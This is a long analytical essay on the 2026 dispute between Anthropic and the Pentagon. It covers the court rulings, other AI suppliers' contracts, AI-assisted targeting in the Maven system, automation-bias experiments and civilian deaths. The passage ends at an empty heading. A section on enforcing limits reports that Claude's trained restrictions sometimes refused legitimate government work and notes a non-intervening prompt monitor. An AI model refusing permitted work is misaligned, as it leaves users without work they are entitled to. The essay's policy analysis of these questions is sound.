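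Michael's reasons were partly about command. According to him, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. If that is what they meant, it would be unworkable in missile defence. Michael also worried that Anthropic could change how the model behaved. He pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before it acted that the company had no objection to that use. Still, a military customer would understandably be uneasy when a supplier starts asking about particular operations.

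On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

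Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The formal notice, dated 3 March, arrived on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

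### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. The courts' decisions differ partly because Congress defined "supply chain risk" differently in each law.

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" an information technology product |
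| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Decision | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 2 to 1, on 25 September 2026 |
| Finding on free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |

In California, Lin blocked the measures provisionally on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. The government first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. It dropped that argument once it was clear that the company had no access to delivered models, and argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned". The required risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, but Lin found that it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. She concluded that the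 government had wanted to make a public example of a critic.

Lin did not decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise, and she stressed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who writes for a think tank close to the administration, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when its supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

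The appeals court gave that uncertainty much more weight. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as needed. Katsas accepted that the company's intentions were noble, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic can't switch off a model it has delivered, but it shapes how each new version behaves. Katsas thought the Pentagon couldn't be expected to keep the old version for ever.

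Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of neighboring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion and deception, not an openly stated contract term. Bot Mutiny quotes her warning about the choice Anthropic's replacement would now face: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The two courts could both be right about the statutes, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. Their findings on speech are harder to reconcile, and Michael's memo partly supports both. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and grew again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The judges disagree about whether a company that refused quietly would more likely have been treated the same way or only have lost the contract.

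According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Lin's final order permanently blocks the measures she struck down, including the ban on contractors having any dealings with Anthropic. But the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The financial harm is disputed. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, and noted that Amodei had publicly said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected (order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

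Both cases may continue. In August, news reports said the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The judges had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that they would probably agree, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but they do show that the judges are willing to reverse such rulings.

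For now, the D.C. ruling makes it safer for a supplier to settle its limits before an army installs the software, or not to sell at all. A company whose model is already part of Maven could be excluded for defending terms the Pentagon had earlier accepted.

### What other suppliers accepted

*Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic. OpenAI published parts of the contract. The contract allows the Pentagon to use the company's AI for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". After public criticism, OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans.

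The weapons clause sounds close to Anthropic's limit but restricts much less. Directive 3000.09 lets some weapons attack without a person's approval, so the clause can allow it too. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the directive as it stood in January 2023, so a later, looser version wouldn't widen what the Pentagon may do. If a court read the contract that way, it would protect against a rewrite of the directive, but it wouldn't add any requirement that the 2023 text lacks.

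OpenAI also relied on technical arrangements. It would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve staff with security clearances. It argued that a model in a data centre can't power a fully autonomous weapon, which needs software on board. This argument holds for a drone that loses its radio link, but less well for software that commands many drones from a server. Amodei called the arrangements "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his opinion needs some discounting. However, some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

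Less is public about the other contracts. According to press reports, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed in February 2026 to all lawful uses on classified systems, but the text has not been published. Google reportedly accepted "any lawful government purpose" in April. Its contract reportedly includes a statement that the AI isn't intended for autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions. If those reports are accurate, Google has stated a preference that it can't enforce under the contract. The Pentagon announced in May that several more companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, would provide AI on classified networks for lawful operational use.

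Within about three months, most of Anthropic's main competitors had accepted the formula it refused. As in 2018, the Pentagon kept the capability despite one company's refusal. Anthropic's refusal led OpenAI to publish contract terms that would probably otherwise have stayed private.

### Which model Maven used in the Iran war

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The Washington Post reported that Maven was using Claude in the opening days, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Post said the system suggested targets, gave their locations and ranked them by priority.

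In June a different account emerged in a lawsuit that opponents of a giant xAI data centre had brought over air pollution from its gas turbines. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. L'Orient Today reports that the department argued in a brief of 15 June that cutting off the power would threaten national security. In support, Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley swore that Maven used the "Grok Gov Model". Common Dreams quotes him describing it as "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products. He stated that US forces had sent more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The Debrief quotes him calling this a testament to the efficiency "made possible by the Grok Gov Model".

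The two accounts don't directly contradict each other, because Maven can run more than one language model. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* says that Claude powered Maven before the change of suppliers. But the timing is hard to reconcile. Spill notes that Stanley gave no dates for Grok's deployment and credited the 2,000 strikes to "MSS workflows", meaning the Maven Smart System as a whole. Stanley's figure works out at 500 targets a day, well above the war's average of about 340, so it probably describes the first few days. At that point xAI's reported agreement on classified systems was less than a week old, and the Pentagon still had six months to remove Claude.

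There is therefore good evidence that Claude was part of Maven before the war and that a Grok model was part of it by mid-June. Claude was very probably still in use during the first strikes. Grok may have been in use then too, but Stanley's statement doesn't establish how much Grok did, and he made it in a case where the government wanted to show that xAI was important. The Post relied on unnamed sources, who may have had reasons to stress Claude's role while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

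Neither account identifies a specific target proposed by a language model. Headlines about Grok firing missiles greatly exaggerate its role, since image detectors find most of Maven's targets and language models mainly help with related work. A log of which model handled each request would settle the question, but the Pentagon has not released one.

### How a supplier could enforce a limit

Lin found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual. A supplier can enforce a contract only if it can learn of a breach, and Anthropic couldn't see what Pentagon users typed. If a unit linked Claude to a launcher detector and fire-control software, then removed the step in which an officer approves each target, Anthropic would know only if an insider told it. That person could go to prison for revealing classified information. If the company did find out, it might have to sue using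 evidence it wasn't allowed to show in open court. It could more easily refuse to supply the next version, but the unit would still have the current one.

A supplier can also train the model to refuse some requests. This is the only limit built into the model, so it goes with the model onto a classified network. But the model has only the information it is given. If a program sends Claude a list of fifteen vehicles to rank by threat, Claude can't tell whether an officer will study the ranking or software will send the first entry directly to a gun battery. Anthropic could train Claude to refuse all such rankings, but Claude would then also refuse ordinary intelligence work that Anthropic's terms allow.

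Refusals at the wrong moment could also get people killed, for example if a model declined to summarise a report on rocket launchers during an attack. Lawfare describes the government's concern that undisclosed guardrails could put troops and civilians at risk. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. In the milder case that Lin examined, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in 2025, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new version of Claude before military use, which should catch frequent refusals but could easily miss rare ones.

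Control over deployment is stronger, because a supplier that runs the model on its own servers can scan requests, block some and cut off a customer. Anthropic could do none of this on the Pentagon's systems. After handing over the model, it could not access, alter or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene.

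Anthropic could have asked for more control, but this would have strengthened the Pentagon's main objection, because commanders fear that a supplier could switch off its model in the middle of an operation. Giving up that ability helped the company in California but didn't fully protect it. In Washington, the majority thought that being able to shape the next version gave the company enough control. A supplier that trains its own models can hardly give up that influence.

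An audit would avoid part of this problem, since an auditor who reads the logs a month later can't stop an operation. Auditors with security clearances could check whether officers really approved the strikes that Claude helped to prepare, and how long they took. But the Pentagon decides who gets access to a classified network, which logs they see and what they may tell the supplier. China's Fudan University, in an analysis of US military AI, doubts that principles fully become "verifiable constraints" in such settings. Both sides might accept the Pentagon's inspector general as auditor, because the office already handles classified material and has no commercial interest in the result. The contract would still have to define a breach, because "lethal autonomous warfare" doesn't specify how much an officer must do before approving a target.

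## Whether people can review machine recommendations at speed

How much an officer can do before approving a target depends partly on how many other targets are waiting. In Bloomberg's 2024 reporting on Maven, a targeting officer estimated signing off on about 30 targets an hour without the software and about 80 with it, which works out to about 120 and 45 seconds per target. The faster pace weakens the check if the officer used to spend some of the lost 75 seconds looking at the picture, but does no harm if that time went to copying coordinates between screens.

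The numbers were much larger in the campaign against Iran. CSIS writes that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, which was ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Harper's figures for the whole campaign average about 342 targets a day, or one about every four minutes.

Commentators sometimes infer from such rates how long people spent considering each target. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* uses an average of about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks to calculate that, in theory, each target got just under three minutes of analysis.

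### Why a strike rate is not a review time

Many people review targets in parallel, whereas that calculation would be right only if one person examined every target in turn. A supermarket with 30 tills open can serve a customer every ten seconds even if each customer spends five minutes at the till. Similarly, the number of people reviewing targets at any moment equals the rate at which targets arrive multiplied by the time each one takes. At 342 targets a day, two hours of staff time per target comes to 684 hours, which would take 57 people on 12-hour shifts. The first day's 1,000 targets would need about 167 people. US forces could probably have found that many, though this doesn't show that they did.

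The rate matters more when one person must approve every target. A general who approved all 1,000 of the first day's targets would have had at most 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping.

Noema also mentions a goal of 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave under four seconds for each. Army Times describes the 18th Airborne Corps' goal as helping a commander process "1,000 tactical decisions an hour", which would presumably include decisions to reject a target or move a drone. If a cell of 20 people divided those decisions, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, which is still very little time.

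Staff also prepare many targets long before a war. A missile factory doesn't move, so analysts may have spent days on its file over several years, and the officer who approves the strike may only need to confirm that nothing has changed. Skipping that check can be disastrous. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that on the first day of the war a missile hit a school in Minab that had been part of a naval compound until it was walled off between 2013 and 2016. According to Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, a commentary on the war, an outdated US intelligence database still listed the building as military. If so, a brief look at a recent photograph would have helped more than extra time with the old file.

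Official statements don't establish how long people spent reviewing recommendations. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's claim that AI can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds, but those processes could be gathering data, checking it or both. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* rejects the claim that forces approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review. It argues that the systems don't make decisions independently, which doesn't rule out people making them too quickly.

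To find out, outsiders would need a few facts about a random sample of targets. The most important are how many minutes each reviewer had the file open, which images they looked at, and when someone last checked the target against new information. The number of targets each reviewer handled in a shift and how often people at each step rejected targets would also help. The Pentagon should report planned targets separately from those that appeared during the fighting, because a combined average could hide the difference. If 800 targets got three hours each and 200 got 30 seconds, the average would be about 2 hours 24 minutes. The Pentagon could publish all of this without revealing locations or names.

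### What the experiments found

People can trust a machine too much or too little. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, partly because the system misidentified them and its operators tended to rely on its automated settings. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

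Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a similar task. Participants had 10 seconds, or 7 in harder rounds, to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

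People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all of them right. These figures include both over-trust and sensible correction, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong.

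Kahn and her co-authors separated the two when they repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, and the public did so 9.0% of the time. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

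The cadets may have done better because of their training, but the experiment can't prove it, since people weren't randomly assigned to West Point and the two surveys were three years apart. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this probably overstates their distrust. The number of rounds in the analysis is close to the number in which cadets received any AI advice on the easier images, so the 45% seems to include many rounds in which they had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

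Australian officer cadets paid even less attention to the machine. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot only if they saw hostile intent. Some films had labels that imitated detection software, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference, although a study this small could easily have missed a moderate effect.

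The object in the stranger's hand mattered far more. In one set of films, the published estimates imply that cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger held a camera. A correct label apparently did little to stop them from shooting strangers with cameras. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them.

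In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants judged whether people in ambiguous images were enemy fighters or civilians, and a robot then disagreed at random. Participants reversed their judgment in most cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy dropped substantially.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, comes closest to imitating a real targeting system. They rebuilt the interface of a system in military use and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, says participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from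 software, especially if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information removed the gap. Neither summary says how large the gap was.

This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers always defer to machines. It doesn't show that they review machine recommendations well, because someone who distrusts software may reject good recommendations as often as bad ones. The result contrasts with the Israeli officer's account of spending about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's junior targets. People in an experiment have no commander asking for more targets, which may explain much of the difference.

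Studies of attitudes are weaker evidence. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that their trust in AI depended on technical, operational and oversight conditions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, but people who defer to a machine may not notice it, and few would admit it.

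Medicine provides better evidence on experts. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI suggestion was right, but fewer than half when it was wrong. Language models can mislead experts too. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI, advice from a language model on six written cases. Doctors who received only correct advice scored about 85%, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%.

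These results may be mixed because people resist bad advice when they can easily check it. The West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and the Australians could see the stranger on film. Holbrook's participants had much less information to check the advice against. If so, an analyst who sees a box around a farm lorry in a sharp photograph has a fair chance of catching the error, and a better chance than an officer who sees only a merged track or a language model's summary. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies differ in so many other ways.

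| Study | How it resembles targeting | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Friend or enemy, little time, partly hidden objects | Ordinary adults; no civilians; advice right or wrong at random |
| Kahn and colleagues | Same task, with future army officers | Cadets had little or no experience of targeting |
| Dobos and colleagues | Shoot or hold fire under rules of engagement | One person on film at close range; no queue of targets |
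| Holbrook and colleagues | Fighter or civilian, uncertain images, a decision to kill | The adviser was a human-like robot that disagreed at random |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Realistic interface, military staff, civilians at risk | Measured willingness to approve; nobody's life at stake |

### Possible remedies

Showing uncertainty seems to help if the estimates are accurate. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, so they did use information about reliability. That description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so false assurances would probably have the same effect. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) found that people answering medical questions agreed less with a language model and were more accurate when its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Explanations are riskier.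 The ones in *Black Box Warfare* made soldiers more willing to accept the software's advice, which helps only if the advice is good. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the best designs get people to verify the output independently, while simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

Designers could also ask for a person's judgment before showing the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and similar methods with 199 people choosing healthier meals. Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who received ordinary explanations, though they disliked these methods most. Holbrook's participants also gave their own answers first, but most still deferred to the machine, so the method doesn't always work. It also leaves a record of what the person thought before seeing the label. Maven could show an analyst the picture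 without the word "launcher", ask what it is and then reveal the label. This would add a few seconds per target. It would be harder with a language model's summary, because the analyst would have to read the original reports first.

Planted test cases are probably the most useful remedy, because they keep reviewers alert and measure how well they do. Airport software already inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener about the test. Such tests are useful when real errors are rare, because people miss rare items more often. In laboratory searches by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people missed 7% of objects that appeared in half of the images but 30% of objects that appeared in one image in a hundred. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose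 accuracy varied. So as Maven's detectors improve, analysts may become worse at catching the mistakes that remain. A planted target could reach a gun crew, so the software would have to block it before the order to fire.

A second reviewer can catch more errors, but only by judging independently. If two reviewers each catch 70% of wrong recommendations and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 91%. If half of the errors that the first reviewer misses would fool any reviewer, the total can't exceed 85%. Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each scan to catch more errors. The Dratsch result suggests that the second reviewer shouldn't see the machine's label before judging, and they shouldn't see the first reviewer's approval either. A second review roughly doubles the staff time, which would be easier to justify for a house than for a missile launcher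 in an empty desert.

Limits on pace address the problem of software finding targets faster than people can check them. Suppose 20 analysts can each review six targets an hour, but 200 arrive every hour. The queue grows by 80 an hour unless the army adds staff, drops targets or shortens the reviews. Shortening the reviews is the easiest choice during a war, so a limit set beforehand would at least make a commander give a reason for doing it. The 18th Airborne Corps slowed its own process in a 2020 exercise when its staff fell behind. The evidence that more time would improve decisions is less direct. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them three seconds less. Those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the shorter time may not be the cause.

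Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany make a separate argument for restricting AI-assisted strikes. The law permits armies to attack lawful targets but doesn't require them to, and in the past they attacked fewer than the law allowed because they couldn't find them all. Software removes that limit. They propose stricter rules on civilian harm, but a limit on pace would also restore some of the old restraint, even if reviewers made no mistakes. It would need an exception for urgent targets, such as a launcher about to fire, and commanders would be tempted to call many targets urgent.

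Training is easy to order, but its effect is hard to judge. In February 2026 the U.S. Army held a week of lessons for Maven instructors, and it has been developing a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for operators. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it more than people with none, so a short course could conceivably increase over-trust. The West Point result is more encouraging, though those cadets had years of military education. The doctors in Qazi's study still made mistakes after 20 hours of training. A course in which soldiers practise on wrong recommendations and learn afterwards which ones they missed would probably help more than a lecture on automation bias.

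### Evidence that would show review is real

A rejection rate is easy to publish but can mislead. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Careful reviewers might reject 85 of the wrong ones and 15 good ones. People clicking at random might reject 10 wrong ones and 90 good ones. Both groups would report a 10% rejection rate.

Testers could distinguish the two groups by planting errors, since the careful reviewers would catch about 85% of them and the others about 10%. The test needn't be large, because if reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 71% and 87%. Testers would also need to include correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

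Analysts should also reject more detections when the software becomes less accurate. If the share of wrong detections rises from 10% to 40% when the software is used over forest instead of desert, but analysts still reject only 10%, they are mostly deferring to the software. The Pentagon could look for this pattern in its own records if someone later checked a sample of the detections for errors.

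These results would mean little unless the tests ran at a wartime pace with tired people. Testers could give the same staff 20, 40 and 80 targets an hour. If the staff caught 85% of the planted errors at 20 an hour but only 40% at 80, 80 would be too fast, however confident the officer felt. Language model summaries would be worth testing separately, since skill at checking photographs may not carry over to text. The acceptable catch rate would depend on the strike, but testers could compare each result with how many errors the same people catch when they have unlimited time.

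Exercises are well suited to such tests. An Air Force squadron in Nevada gave targeting teams real-time AI recommendations during four days of simulated battle, using software developed under the Maven Smart System, according to Military Times' *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (2025). The aims included faster decisions and less mental strain. Organisers of such an exercise choose the simulated targets, so they could hide a few farm lorries among the launchers and count how many of the lorries the teams approve as targets.

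## Whether AI targeting has reduced harm to civilians

Organisers of an exercise can count how many civilian vehicles, such as farm lorries, a team approves as targets, but they can't measure actual harm to civilians. Researchers need wartime records to find out whether AI has made real strikes safer for civilians. Those records are incomplete and often secret, and other things always changed along with the software, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

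The most direct attempt so far to test whether AI targeting has reduced harm to civilians is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven arrived there. Airwars, a British organisation that tracks civilian harm in war, published the analysis with The Intercept on 18 November 2026. The Intercept ran it under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

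### Somalia before and after Maven

According to Katrina Manson's book on the project, Maven's detectors reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Shabibi's analysis covers the two years before that and the two years after. For each period, it gives the number of alleged US strikes and the minimum number of civilians they killed, using the lowest figure where reports of a strike disagree. The totals below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's version of the analysis. The deaths per strike are calculated from those totals.

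| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | Up 32% |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | Up at least 40% |

About two thirds of the extra deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 deaths came from a higher toll per strike. Maven could have contributed to both the number of strikes and the toll per strike, since it was meant to find more targets faster as well as to identify them correctly.

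The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to slightly more than one in five (about 32 of 153), could be due to chance. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap at least that wide would still appear about one time in four.

Counts of civilian deaths also vary by source. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* lists 45 air and drone strikes in 2018, with two to eight civilians reported killed. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that by February 2020 US Africa Command, which runs the campaign, had admitted two civilian deaths, while Airwars estimated 71 to 139 since 2007.

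Airwars' own totals also differ. The two minimums in the new analysis add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Common Dreams had earlier quoted an Airwars minimum of 92 for the whole period since 2007. The totals can't be based on the same records. Airwars may have added or revised incidents since the earlier count, or the new analysis may include more of the disputed ones. In one disputed incident, Airwars (2018) records a strike that reportedly wounded a woman and several children, but classes the strike as a claim from a single source and the harm as contested.

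The increase is probably real if Airwars counted both periods the same way. But a difference of 19 deaths is small compared with the gaps between these counts.

### What else changed in Somalia

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that US forces had previously needed near certainty that a strike would harm no civilians, but afterwards needed only reasonable certainty. He thought the change had made a huge difference to civilian casualties. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges these factors.

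The looser rules applied throughout the two years after Maven's arrival but for only about nine months of the two years before it, so comparing the two periods partly compares the old rules with the new ones. Strikes had also increased before the algorithms reached Somalia. Amnesty counted 34 in 2017 after Trump's declaration.

Since then, the number of strikes has depended more on who was president than on the use of Maven. US forces carried out 63 strikes in 2019 but only 51 in all four years of Joe Biden's presidency, according to Common Dreams, although Maven was expanding at the time. The number rose again in Trump's second term. *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports 91 strikes in 2026 by early November. If Maven made strikes more frequent, its effect was clearly smaller than that of decisions made in Washington.

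It is also unknown how many of the 153 strikes used Maven, because the military classifies that information. The number may have been small at first, since special operators in Somalia initially found the software useless and disconnected it. The "after" figures include any strikes planned without AI, even though those strikes can't show AI's effects.

With this much information missing, the software could have either reduced or increased deaths per strike and produced the same figures. If the looser rules alone raised deaths per strike by 65% and the software cut them by 20%, the combined result would be the 32% rise shown in the table. The rise would also be 32% if the rules raised deaths per strike by only 10% and the software raised them by another 20%.

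Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair response, because people who say that a weapon system protects civilians should be able to show it. But it is a much weaker claim than that AI caused more harm, and these figures could not have revealed a modest benefit. The article itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. Its headline in The Intercept is literally true, but many readers will take it to mean that the AI caused the deaths.

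### The vehicle near Barisha

Individual strikes can show how software was used in targeting decisions. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm worker named Barakat home from an olive press. US helicopters attacked their vehicle and killed both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

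In 2026, Manson revealed Maven's part in the attack. Most US surveillance that night was focused on the compound, and the software detected a vehicle that observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack. Shabibi believes this was Barakat's vehicle, and the time and place fit. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review that followed an NPR investigation.

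If Shabibi is right, the software found a vehicle, as it was supposed to, so an accuracy test would count this as a success. It couldn't determine who was inside or whether they meant any harm. Yet without the alert, the commander might never have noticed the vehicle, and the two men might be alive. AI can therefore contribute to civilian deaths without making a mistake, which is one reason a better detection rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer civilians killed.

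The commander had to decide quickly during a raid, and defenders of the software could fairly point out that the same alert would have saved American lives if the vehicle had been full of gunmen. That argument is about protecting soldiers and doesn't support the claim that AI spares civilians.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said later that month that computer vision had helped identify the targets. It was the first time the US military had publicly said it used computer vision in this way for particular strikes.

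One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), from a joint investigation with The Independent, reports that the Pentagon accepted responsibility for his death and sent his family a letter of condolence in January 2025. The family told Airwars that they had received no compensation. Sources differ on how many civilian deaths the military acknowledged. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that the military said in late 2024 that two were "more likely than not", while Airwars writes that it admitted one.

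When reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second answer greatly weakens the first, because investigators who have no record of AI use would find no indication of it even if AI had been used. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and says the assessments have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

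Maven helped to choose targets that night, but it is not known whether it helped to choose this one. Even if it did, the car could have been a lawful target that the software identified correctly. The mistake may have been to overlook a man standing beside the car, or he may have walked up to it after the last check.

### The school in Minab

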